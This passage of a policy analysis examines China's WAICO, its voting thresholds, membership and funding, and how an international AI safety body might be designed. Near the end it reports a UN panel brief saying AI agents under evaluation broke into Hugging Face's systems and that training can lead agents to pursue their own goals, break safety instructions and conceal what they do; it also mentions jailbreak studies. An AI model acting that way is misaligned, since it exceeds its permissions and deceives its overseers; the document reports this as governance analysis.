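- aligning and coordinating AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- cooperating on research and encouraging an open-source ecosystem
- promoting global AI governance in step with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations

The list does not include inspection. If a member's company trained a dangerous model, WAICO could discuss it, but nothing on the list would let it demand documents or send inspectors. The civilian limit may also be hard to apply. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both a bank's engineers and a military hacking unit, and a government could use the limit to keep awkward questions about such a model off the agenda.

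It is less clear whether WAICO could bind its members. Magliveras thinks it might produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. WAICO's functions give that idea little support, because governments can align and coordinate their rules without accepting any obligation. After the signing, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV also reassured prospective members that joining would bring no "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development and would not affect its cooperation with third parties. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, but a sponsor that planned strict common rules would be unlikely to recruit members this way.

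WAICO will have two main organs, a Council and a Secretariat. All members sit on the Council, which makes decisions and elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. Magliveras found no details of the chairperson's powers, which will presumably depend on rules of procedure that the Council has yet to write. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a technical committee on safety without amending the agreement.

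Any state may apply to join. The agreement sets no membership criteria, but the Council must approve each application. According to SESEC, the Council may also admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. A member that wants to leave WAICO must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

The funding rules are unusual. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into ten classes, with an extra class for the least developed. WAICO may also accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from cooperative projects. An AI company could therefore help fund an organisation that coordinates AI rules. The Council would have to approve the gift, and the money must not distort WAICO's purposes, but a Council whose members want training and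 equipment might not scrutinise a large donation closely.

### Eighteen votes out of 38

Article 7 requires two-thirds of the members to be present before the Council can decide anything. Members must first try to reach consensus. If they have "exhausted" every effort and still disagree, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

Magliveras assumes one vote per member. On that assumption, the quorum for 38 members is 26, and if only 26 come and all of them vote, 18 can decide for everyone, which is less than half of the membership. Organisations usually count abstainers as not voting, so if six of the 26 abstained, 14 votes could be enough.

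The table shows how the figures change with the membership, assuming that nobody abstains.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed when only a quorum attends | Votes that can block when everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the minimum) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 (those at the ceremony) | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 38 (all founding states) | 26 | 18 | 13 |
| 65 (if all 27 EU states joined) | 44 | 30 | 22 |

Any 13 of the 38 members can block a decision, either by voting against it or by staying away, because the other 25 would be one short of a quorum. China has one vote and no veto, so it would need 12 partners to block a decision and 25 to pass one at a full meeting. This gives it much less formal power than it has at the AIIB, where it has a veto, but it shouldn't have much trouble finding 12 partners. Eight of the other nine SCO members have signed the agreement, as have Cuba, Venezuela, Cambodia and Laos.

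Attendance could matter more than the formal thresholds. The Council's plenary meets once a year, and a small state with few AI specialists may see little reason to send one of them. Eighteen votes are much easier to assemble than 26, particularly for a sponsor that offers other members training and technology. But because of the fallback vote, a single government could not stop WAICO from publishing a warning about an AI system, whereas at the SCO it could.

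Newcomers would have little power at first. If all 38 founders voted together at a full meeting, 20 newcomers voting together could block them, since 19 would still leave the founders with exactly the required two-thirds. But the founders will not always agree, and if six of them sided with the newcomers, 11 newcomers would be enough. A large group from outside could therefore gain a blocking minority fairly quickly, but would need 76 members to outvote all the founders.

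The first members to ratify may have the most influence. Magliveras warns that WAICO could begin with three members, and that two of them would make a quorum. He adds that one vote could then carry a decision, but that would be true only if the other member abstained, since a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. His wider concern is sound, because China and two partners could adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions before anyone else had a vote. Later members could change these only by consensus or a two-thirds vote, so signatories that care about the details have good reason to ratify soon or to ask China to wait for them.

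### Who signed, and who did not

SESEC's list of the first 37 members places 16 states in Asia, including Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Two-fifths would be a more accurate estimate, and China alone accounts for more than 40% of the members' combined population.

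The group extends beyond China's closest friends. Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya, Senegal and Malaysia have their own foreign policies and good relations with Western governments. Vietnam signed despite its dispute with China over the South China Sea. Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy in September 2024, according to Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. It evidently saw no conflict in signing both.

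Hárs gives debt as a reason for some signatures and says that Ethiopia and Kenya "had little choice" after Chinese investment in their infrastructure. Debt may have influenced them, but Angola, which has borrowed more from China than any other African country, is not among the signatories. Hárs was also surprised that only ten African states signed at the ceremony. Three more signed within two weeks.

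Every founder of the New Development Bank and every member of the SCO is on the list except India. Hárs suggests that India stayed out because Pakistan was joining and because India looks to European regulation as a model. Pakistan's presence cannot be enough of a reason, since India belongs to the SCO and the AIIB alongside Pakistan. The European model seems a weak reason too, because WAICO would not stop India from copying European law. India hosted its own global AI summit in February 2026 and may prefer to lead developing countries on AI rather than join a group led by China.

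Other absences may hurt the organisation's technical work more. Singapore, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all helped to found the AIIB and have money or expertise to offer on AI, but none is among the 37. China would therefore be by far the strongest AI power in the organisation, followed by Russia and Brazil. The AIIB's members, by contrast, include Germany, Britain and India.

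### Has China stopped seeking Western members?

The International Organization for Mediation, another recent Chinese project, has drawn a similar group of states. It helps settle disputes between states, between states and foreign investors, and between companies. Thirty-three states signed its convention on 30 May 2025, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Cambodia, Serbia, Belarus and Cuba, which have all signed the WAICO agreement too. Mediation is voluntary, so a government gives up very little by joining.

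| | AIIB, 2015 | Mediation organisation, 2025 | WAICO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding states | 57 | 33 at the ceremony | 38 |
| G7 members | 4 | 0 | 0 among the first 37 |
| EU members at the time | 14 | 0 | 0 among the first 37 |
| India | Yes | No | Not among the first 37 |

Neither new organisation formally excludes Western states. China's foreign ministry said after the ratification that it welcomed more countries to join, according to Xinhua. But a German or Canadian finance minister would not take China's emphasis on the Global South, a common term for developing countries, as an invitation. In the same statement, the ministry promised to focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Xi had called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South when he opened the July conference (Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation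 organization* (2026)).

China also had more reason to seek Western members for the AIIB in 2015 than it does for WAICO. The AIIB needed creditworthy shareholders because it sells bonds, but a forum that trains officials and shares open-source models can run on Chinese money. China made promises on procurement and environmental standards to attract Western members to the AIIB. The equivalent for WAICO would be promises about human rights or independent checks on AI systems, and Chinese officials have not emphasized either when promoting it.

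But Western governments stayed out of WAICO. Hárs attributes the American absence to the Trump administration's opposition to regulating AI, and the European absence to the EU's own AI Act. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at a think tank in Bratislava, notes in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that the United States has since introduced reviews of frontier models before release, which weakens the first explanation. Neither explanation fits WAICO's functions very well, because a member would not have to accept any regulation or give up its own. Rivalry with China and reluctance to lend the organisation prestige are more likely reasons.

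China seems to have stopped designing its organisations around what Western governments want, though it still lets them apply. A stronger test would depend on private information about who received the draft. If China sent it to European governments before July and they declined, it was still trying to include them, but if only friendly governments received it, the openness was mostly for show.

### Beijing's case

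China's argument starts with representation. Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote in November 2026 that AI governance lags far behind the technology and that developing countries are seriously under-represented in it. This is hard to dispute. The Global Partnership on AI, which SESEC compares with WAICO, is linked to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Lesotho would have the same vote as China in WAICO's Council, which is more than most international organisations dealing with money or technology offer a country as small as Lesotho.

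Access to AI is probably the bigger attraction. A health ministry in Zambia that wants to use AI needs trained staff, computing power and a model it can afford long before it needs a safety regulator for frontier models. Xi announced training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI system for weather warnings, according to CEIAS. Chinese companies already release capable models that anyone can download and run. Blablová adds that confusing American policies, such as brief export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, may make China look like the steadier supplier. A government whose hospital software depends on a foreign model has good reason to worry about losing access to that model.

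China also promises to respect sovereignty and to support the UN rather than compete with it. One of WAICO's functions is to bring global AI governance closer to the UN's process, and CCTV lists support for the UN among WAICO's three priorities. Magliveras expects WAICO's work to influence the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026.

However, Hárs points out that UN Secretary-General Guterres called for stricter regulation of AI while in Shanghai but did not explicitly endorse WAICO. Economic Daily also complains that AI governance is fragmented, but a new organisation without the United States, the EU or India adds one more forum, and it can reduce fragmentation only if the others agree to work with it.

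### What the critics fear

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, expects WAICO to make China's approach to AI seem normal. That approach rests on "cyber sovereignty", which in his view means deference to state control of information. In his contribution to the CEIAS collection, he argues that organisations shape international practice by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks, even if nobody follows their formal decisions. Members could then promote China's approach in more influential forums.

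Hárs noticed that none of the official statements on WAICO mentioned human rights, apart from a reference to safe use that could be stretched to include them. The Council of Europe's convention, which the EU ratified in May 2026, has human rights in its title. The omission matters most to people whose governments already use AI for surveillance, since a seminar on AI for public security could teach police to find either missing children or protesters.

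Caster relies mainly on what China says outside WAICO, including a paper on cyber governance that it presented at the UN the week of the signing. WAICO has not yet trained an official or adopted a standard. And if sovereignty means that members keep control of their own rules, Brazil can pass a law that protects rights as strongly as Europe's, and WAICO could not object.

This makes it less likely that China will impose standards through the Council. Blablová thinks they may spread through the technology instead. A ministry that adopts a Chinese model also adopts the developer's choices about safeguards and which topics the model will refuse to discuss, and a country that trains its engineers on Chinese systems will find it expensive to switch. Chinese models were already spreading without WAICO because they are cheap and have permissive licences, so the organisation might only speed this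 up. García Herrero, an economist writing in the same collection, sees the spread of open models as China's strategy for competing with American companies, though one that leaves Chinese companies with very little profit.

Critics often complain that WAICO is vague. Blablová says that it seems mostly to group together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that its announcements, like those of other recent Chinese initiatives, leave much unexplained. She also expects it to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN, where WAICO's 38 states make up about a fifth of the membership. They would not always vote together, but the annual meetings would give China a regular opportunity to ask for their support.

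### How much of the mandate concerns safety

Safety appears in one of WAICO's four purposes, as Magliveras summarises them, but is not named in any of its six functions. The function on governance rules and technical standards could cover safety, but it could equally cover unrelated matters such as data formats. The three priorities that CCTV reported are capacity building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN. If China wanted a body to set safety standards, as Outlook Business reported in 2025, that aim had become a much lower priority by the time of signing.

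Chinese officials might object that sharing AI and making it safe cannot be separated. As Blablová describes their position, a world where a few countries control AI is itself unsafe, so sharing the technology is a form of safety policy. This is partly right, since a government without AI expertise cannot judge the risks of systems it buys from abroad. But wider access does not by itself prevent a powerful model from helping someone attack a power grid, and it can make that easier. WAICO's support for open-source AI carries this risk, because once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it.

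WAICO could still do useful safety work within its present mandate. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. Many of WAICO's members will use those models, so they have an interest in better testing. A technical committee could download a Chinese model with open weights and test it without permission from its developer or the Chinese government. It could not do this with a model that a company kept private, as the most capable systems usually are before release.

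## Which lessons carry over to a body that judges AI risk?

WAICO has no power to inspect AI developers, so a Chinese-sponsored AI safety body would need a new charter or a much-changed WAICO. One reason for hope is that China has already sponsored a respectable bank, the AIIB, so perhaps it can sponsor a respectable safety body too. China hosts the AIIB and can veto its largest decisions, yet its members have stayed and investors trust it.

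That inference works only if the pressures that kept the bank respectable would also act on a safety body, and most of them would not.

### What keeps a bank honest

A development bank has to satisfy investors, who can refuse to buy its bonds, as the NDB feared they would when it stopped new business with Russia. A safety body would rely on its members' contributions instead. If it suppressed a finding, it would face no pressure from bond investors, and its largest contributor might approve. Insurers and governments that buy AI systems could put similar pressure on it, but only once they depended on its work.

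Loans are also easy to see. The AIIB publishes a list of its projects, so researchers could compare them with its clients' ties to China. A model test leaves outsiders much less to check. The result depends on which version of the model the testers had, what tools they gave it and how long they tried. A full account of how a model helped to plan an attack would also help attackers, so the body might have to publish its conclusion without the evidence. Outsiders might never hear about the tests it chose not to run.

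The AIIB built its reputation over ten years on transactions that both sides wanted, since governments apply for its loans. A developer with a dangerous model, however, has strong reasons to avoid being tested, and a safety body's reputation would depend on how it handled the few findings that someone powerful wanted to block.

Frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models, is also concentrated in a few companies and countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks international rules could focus on five to ten companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, place most frontier development in the United States and China. A safety body without the United States would miss many of the models it was meant to assess, whereas an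 infrastructure bank can still find plenty of roads to build without US membership. If the United States did join, almost every important finding would embarrass either it or China, its rival.

The United States does not currently belong to China's WAICO, and China does not belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared 15 AI governance bodies and agreements in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft written before the WAICO signing. They classed WAICO as open to any state and the network as open only to states with shared values. The United States helped to create the network but has since withdrawn from joint testing. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), this leaves the network with an increasingly nominal coordinating role.

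A safety body would have some advantages over a bank. It would not need $100 billion of capital, so it could do without rich shareholders. Any competent laboratory could also repeat its tests on a model if the developer had released the weights, whereas outsiders cannot check a bank's decision to drop a loan proposal this way.

The AIIB's good conduct is weak evidence about how a safety body would behave, because investors helped to enforce that conduct. The lessons about rules carry over much better, because they don't depend on lending money. A sponsor can hold a veto that is not stated in the charter, managers can settle a question by keeping it off the agenda, and states that help write a charter get better terms.

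### Five jobs that need different kinds of trust

People who call for an international AI agency often have different jobs in mind for it. The least demanding is scientific assessment, in which experts review the published evidence and summarise what is known. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for this. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) attributes to the panel an argument for pooling evidence, which is that any one country or company will come across too few AI incidents to spot all the patterns. Such a panel needs authors from many countries and sources that readers can check. The sponsor's nationality matters relatively little, because critics can read the same papers and easily expose a biased summary.

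Shared standards, such as common tests and risk thresholds, need wide membership more than enforcement. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) cites the International Civil Aviation Organization, which states must notify when they depart from its standards. The resulting publicity helped bring about near-universal adoption. WAICO could take a similar approach to AI under its present functions.

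Testing is harder because it ends in a judgement on a named company's product. Testers need access to the model, and other laboratories need enough detail to repeat the tests. Testers must also treat every developer alike, which is where the sponsor's nationality starts to matter a great deal.

Inspectors look for what a government or company has not declared, such as a secret training run in a data centre. Both rivals would have to let them in. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru (2026) that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. His objection is strong for models, which people can copy, but weaker for the chips that train them. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips are handled by only one to three companies each, while each of the goods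 covered by nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors might be able to count chips even if they could never count copies of a model.

Binding limits on AI development require the most trust. A government that holds back its own companies needs to believe that its rival is doing the same, or it will fear falling behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes many ways to check compliance but finds little clarity about how to combine them without creating new weaknesses. An honest agency would help, but neither the United States nor China is likely to rely on an agency's word alone for its security.

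### An unwelcome finding under five rules

Suppose the body's technical staff find that a Chinese company's leading model exceeds a risk threshold all members have agreed on. For example, it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. China is the body's sponsor and does not want the finding published.

The hypothetical body in the table has 48 members: WAICO's 38 founding states, the seven G7 countries, India, South Korea and Singapore. Under the AIIB-style rule, China has 26% of the votes. Under the NDB-style rule, the five BRICS founders have 18.8% each and the other 43 members share about 6%. All members vote unless otherwise noted.

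| Rule | What publication needs | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| AIIB-style, as a major decision | 75% of all votes | China alone |
| AIIB-style, as an ordinary decision | A majority of votes cast | China and members with another 24% |
| NDB-style, as a major decision | Two-thirds of all votes, including four of the five founders | China and one other founder |
| NDB-style, as an ordinary decision | A majority of votes cast | China and two other founders |
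| SCO-style consensus | No objection | China alone |
| WAICO's Article 7 | Two-thirds of those voting, with at least 32 members present | China and 16 others, or 10 others if only 32 members attend |
| Technical staff publish | No vote | Nobody, by voting |

Under the banks' rules, China's ability to block a finding would depend heavily on whether publishing it counts as a major decision or an ordinary one. If the charter classed publication as a major decision, China could accept a modest share of the votes and still protect its companies. Governments negotiating a charter should probably spend as much time on which decisions count as major as on the vote shares.

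It would also be hard to persuade states outside the founding group to accept the NDB-style rule. The United States, Germany and Japan would share 6% of the votes with 40 other states, so they would have almost no say over findings about their own companies' models.

A body that decides by consensus gives every member a veto, including China and the United States. SCO members sometimes go ahead without one of the others. The leaders' declaration on AI, as translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, names nine member states as its authors and leaves out India. Members of an AI safety body could likewise criticise a Chinese model in their own names, but China could stop them from doing so in the body's name.

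Under Article 7, China would have to find 16 partners. The eight other SCO members and four other close partners that signed the WAICO agreement make 12. China would need four more from a list of signatories that, according to SESEC, also includes Myanmar, Nicaragua, Sudan and Serbia. But China might not need to win a vote, because the Council must first exhaust every effort to reach consensus and its plenary meets only once a year. A finding made in August could wait until the following summer, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

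An obvious remedy is to bar a state from voting on its own companies, but the effect depends on the voting rule. Under consensus, China would need only one friendly state to object. Under the AIIB-style 75% rule, it would need friendly states with more than a quarter of the remaining votes, which is a real obstacle. Under Article 7, it would still need 16 partners, because removing China's vote also lowers the threshold for publishing from two-thirds of 48 to two-thirds of 47.

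Reversing the default would do more. If the finding were published automatically unless two-thirds of the members voted to stop it, China would need 31 partners to block it instead of 16. The UN Security Council made a similar change in 2011 for removing names from its al-Qaeda sanctions list.

If technical staff can publish without a vote, China could still try to influence them through their jobs, the budget or access to the model. But these methods take longer than voting against publication, and more people would have to know about them.

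A veto would also reduce the value of favourable findings. Suppose one leading model in five exceeds the threshold and the tests always detect it. If staff publish every result, a model that passes is below the threshold. If China blocks every adverse finding about Chinese models, a Chinese model that appears to pass still has a 20% chance of exceeding the threshold. If it blocks only half of them, the chance is about 11%. A Chinese company with a safe model would therefore struggle to prove its safety to a foreign customer, which gives China some reason to give up the veto.

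### What the published proposals say about votes

Guterres made the most recent high-level appeal at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026. He asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He called for the oversight to be independent but left governments to work out who would control it. The US government has been moving towards self-regulation instead. In September President Trump and leading AI executives signed an agreement that focuses mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

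The more detailed proposals differ most over how much power to give the leading AI states.

| Proposal | Members | Votes | Could China alone stop the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Völkerrechtsblog, July 2026 | Any state | Equal votes in the main assembly; separate rules for a model-testing facility | Depends on the facility's rules |
| Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) | Nine founders, all US allies or the US itself; others may join | US 52%; major decisions also need other founders | No, but the US could |
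| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | As many states as possible, led by the US and China | The two leaders decide by consensus | Yes, if publication counts as a decision of the technical body |

A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog would strengthen WAICO, China's own initiative, by giving it authority to monitor compliance with safety standards. States would sign a general convention first and add protocols as they agreed on more. A Frontier Model Evaluation Facility would have its own protocol and voting rules, so technical members could in principle publish findings that the main assembly disliked. But the facility would remain accountable to the governing council, and its independence would depend heavily on how that accountability worked in practice.

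Forethought, a research organisation, proposes an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would develop models rather than judge other people's. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone, as these need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. China could join but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes Washington would refuse.

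The model for this project is Intelsat, the organisation that set up the global satellite network. Intelsat based its members' votes on how much they used the system, and a private American company ran it for its first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Other countries accepted American dominance because they wanted the satellites. Like the AIIB, and for much the same reason, Intelsat is therefore a better precedent for sharing AI than for judging it.

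Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, and coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor smaller but still substantial ones. The United States and China would initially be the only members of an Executive Council, which would appoint the head of a technical body and approve surprise inspections. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

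In the worked case, this design would let China protect its own company, but the draft does not ask either country to rely on the agency. The two governments would also watch each other with satellites and other intelligence, which the treaty would protect. If China vetoed a finding, the United States could still draw its own conclusions and leave. The other members would have far less information, so the design might satisfy the two rivals but do little to earn the trust of Brazil or Kenya.

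Belfield prefers building an agency in stages, starting with joint tests by government institutes and ending with trial inspections of data centres. Countries would cooperate because only those that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. This is a strong incentive, but it builds on American export controls. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which a Chinese and a Cambridge researcher led jointly, describes such controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation. It recommends a framework centred on the UN. China might well see an agency that controlled access to chips as a way to make the American controls permanent.

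Many of the inspection schemes also depend on technology that does not yet work well enough to support a treaty. The technologies listed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) include chips that record how people use them and mathematical proofs that a developer obeyed the rules during training.

In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding recommend avoiding a single agency and cooperating instead in separate fields such as health care, farming and cybersecurity, where countries have clearer common interests. They base this on evidence of agreement in 714 documents from the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, none of them Chinese-led bodies. Cooperation on crop forecasts could build useful contacts, but somebody would still have to judge the most dangerous models.

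### The price of each safeguard

The worked case supports having technical staff publish their findings and governments decide what to do about them. *Who Can Say No?* suggests a similar rule for a small body that would judge whether organisations had given adequate answers about who can stop risky AI work. The body would show each judgement to the organisation concerned before publishing it, and would print the organisation's reply unchanged beside the judgement. No funder would see a judgement early unless it was the organisation being judged. A global safety body could do the same and allow, say, two weeks for correcting errors.

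If governments cannot vote on findings, none of them could stop a mistaken one in time, and it could do a company enormous harm. Governments will also fight harder over who leads the staff. Some details should stay confidential because they would help attackers, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. If that person answers to the sponsor, the sponsor regains part of its old veto.

Under a double majority, a decision must pass two separate counts. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that relied partly on chatbots, gives two examples. The Council of the EU usually needs votes from at least 55% of its members, representing 65% of the EU's population. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, needs votes from two-thirds of its members and a majority within each of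 several groups of states.

For an AI body, the second count could be a majority of the five states with the most computing capacity. China or the United States would then need two of the others to block a decision. If the group contained only China and the United States, a majority would mean both, so each would have a veto. Those vetoes may be acceptable for binding limits, which would fail anyway if either country refused to obey them. Vetoes over findings would be a serious mistake, because every extra count gives a government that dislikes a finding another chance to stop its publication.

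Reserving seats for states with large computing capacity would help keep both rivals in the body, as similar seats did at the IAEA. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) proposes a comparable arrangement for international AI summits, with a separate track on advanced AI for leading companies and for governments that meet criteria such as national AI capability and authority over leading developers. But people in the excluded countries would face many of the same risks. A permanent seat would also reward countries for building more computing capacity, an odd incentive for a safety body to create. Reviewing the list every few years would make the seats less unfair but strengthen that incentive.

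Recruitment is difficult because many of the people who can test a frontier model work for its developer, a competitor or a government. The AIIB gained credibility by hiring experienced foreigners, and a safety body could do the same if it paid well. Staff on loan from governments would cost less, but they would return to those governments afterwards. The head's independence also depends on the terms of the contract. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the director-general serves four years and can have a second term only if both China and the United States agree. Neither country could easily dismiss the director-general on its own, but a director-general who wanted a second term would have reason not to offend either. A single longer term would remove that incentive, but the body would lose a good leader sooner.

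Whoever writes the funding rules should assume that an angry member will stop paying, as the US government did at IIASA. If a body spends $100 million a year and China pays a third, it loses $33 million when China leaves. If no member may pay more than 15%, it loses at most $15 million. But under that cap the other 47 members would have to pay $85 million every year instead of $67 million, and many of WAICO's signatories are poor. Companies could fill the gap, as WAICO's agreement allows, but some of them would be the developers whose models the body's staff were testing.

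The location of the headquarters partly determines who can put pressure on the staff. A host government issues visas, can monitor communications and has police powers over employees' families. Even if it never used these against a tester, foreign governments would wonder whether it had. Basing the body in a neutral country would ease that worry, but China might pay less for an organisation that brought it less prestige. One compromise would be to hold meetings and training in Shanghai and put the testing laboratory in a neutral country. Two sites would cost more to run than one, and the laboratory could easily lose touch with the governments that needed its results.

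Access to confidential models may be the hardest problem. A company will not hand its weights to an organisation full of citizens of a rival country, because anyone who copied them would have the product. Testers could work on the developer's premises, but they would need a way to confirm that it had given them the real model. National laboratories could instead run the same tests in their own countries and exchange results. This would protect secrets, but it would rely on each government to report honestly on its own companies.

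A new body could avoid the problem at first by testing only models whose weights are already public. It would miss the most capable systems, and it would examine China's leading models much more closely than America's, because Chinese companies release the weights of far more of their best models. That might be a surprisingly good start for a Chinese-sponsored body, if Beijing let it publish the results.

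## Should Western governments join a Chinese-sponsored AI body, stay out, or work elsewhere?

Western governments have little to gain from full membership of WAICO now, but some should probably ask to observe it. Over the next year or two, they can do more about AI risk through a UN panel of scientists, a network of government testing institutes, and direct talks between the United States and China.

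### Where governments stand on WAICO

China's foreign ministry said again on 26 October 2026 that it welcomed more members to WAICO, according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Guterres was polite about the organization in July, calling it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, Xinhua reported.

The US government wants other countries to stay out. In August the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. The draft would bar them from the American AI coalition if they also joined China's, according to a Reuters report relayed in China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026). Washington launched the American coalition, Pax Silica, in late 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals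 and AI models. The department had not sent the letter as of 17 August, according to *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026).

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU in June. On 23 October a Commission spokesman said the EU had received no formal invitation to join WAICO, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). But that same week the Brussels outlet Rapporteur reported that China had offered the Commission membership and that the Commission had told national experts about it, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo. Both accounts could be true if the offer was informal.

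An offer in October would suggest that China wants European members, but not that it wanted Europeans to help write the agreement, which 29 states had already signed in July. The offer would also be odd, because WAICO's agreement lets states join but mentions intergovernmental organisations only as observers, so the EU itself may not be eligible.

Britain, Japan and India seem to have published no detailed position on WAICO. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that cites Euronews, reports that all three had joined Pax Silica by June. Joining doesn't commit them to much, because the declaration is not legally binding. Kazakhstan signed both Pax Silica and WAICO within a month. If Washington carries out its threat, Kazakhstan will be an awkward first case, because the United States wants its minerals.

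### A UN panel that governments cannot edit

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already does part of what an AI safety body would do. General Assembly resolution 79/325 created it in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general chose the candidates through an open call, and the Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so China and the United States can each have at most 5% of the seats. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees cannot serve.

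The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes an American diplomat who called the panel "a significant overreach" and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

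In a preliminary report published on 1 July, the panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, AI would be handling tasks three to eight times as complex by the next annual report. The panel can also publish shorter briefs between reports, and these may be more useful.

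The panel's first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), came out in September, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel said the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, so the US government had no vote to block the brief, even though it concerned an American company.

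It is unclear whether Beijing would accept a similar finding about a Chinese company. Encouragingly, China voted for the panel's members, and its state news agency reported the July findings at length, including co-chair Yoshua Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). But China loses nothing by accepting general warnings or criticism of OpenAI. A brief about an incident at DeepSeek or Alibaba would test whether it accepts criticism of its own companies. China would find it harder to dismiss such a brief as American propaganda, because Washington had opposed the panel.

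The panel's powers are narrow. It reviews existing research and cannot demand access to a model, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The resolution gave it no new budget, so the UN must support it from existing resources. Donors can help by paying for members from developing countries to travel. A small donation from a Western government could therefore make a noticeable difference, and the UN would have to disclose it.

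Consensus among 40 experts can also obscure who is responsible for AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the July report defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it. The September brief partly addresses this objection by naming OpenAI and raising questions about how developers train their agents.

Governments discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for one or two days a year. More than 170 countries attended the first meeting in Geneva in July, according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), and the second will be in New York in 2027. The EU asked the Dialogue to base its discussions on credible, independent science and supported the panel as a source of it. The Dialogue cannot bind anyone, and its main product is a summary by two co-chairs. The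 General Assembly may revisit the mandates of both the panel and the Dialogue in the session that opens in September 2027. Western governments could then ask for the panel to have a right to request test results, and governments that dislike the panel's findings could try to weaken the panel.

### Testing institutes without China

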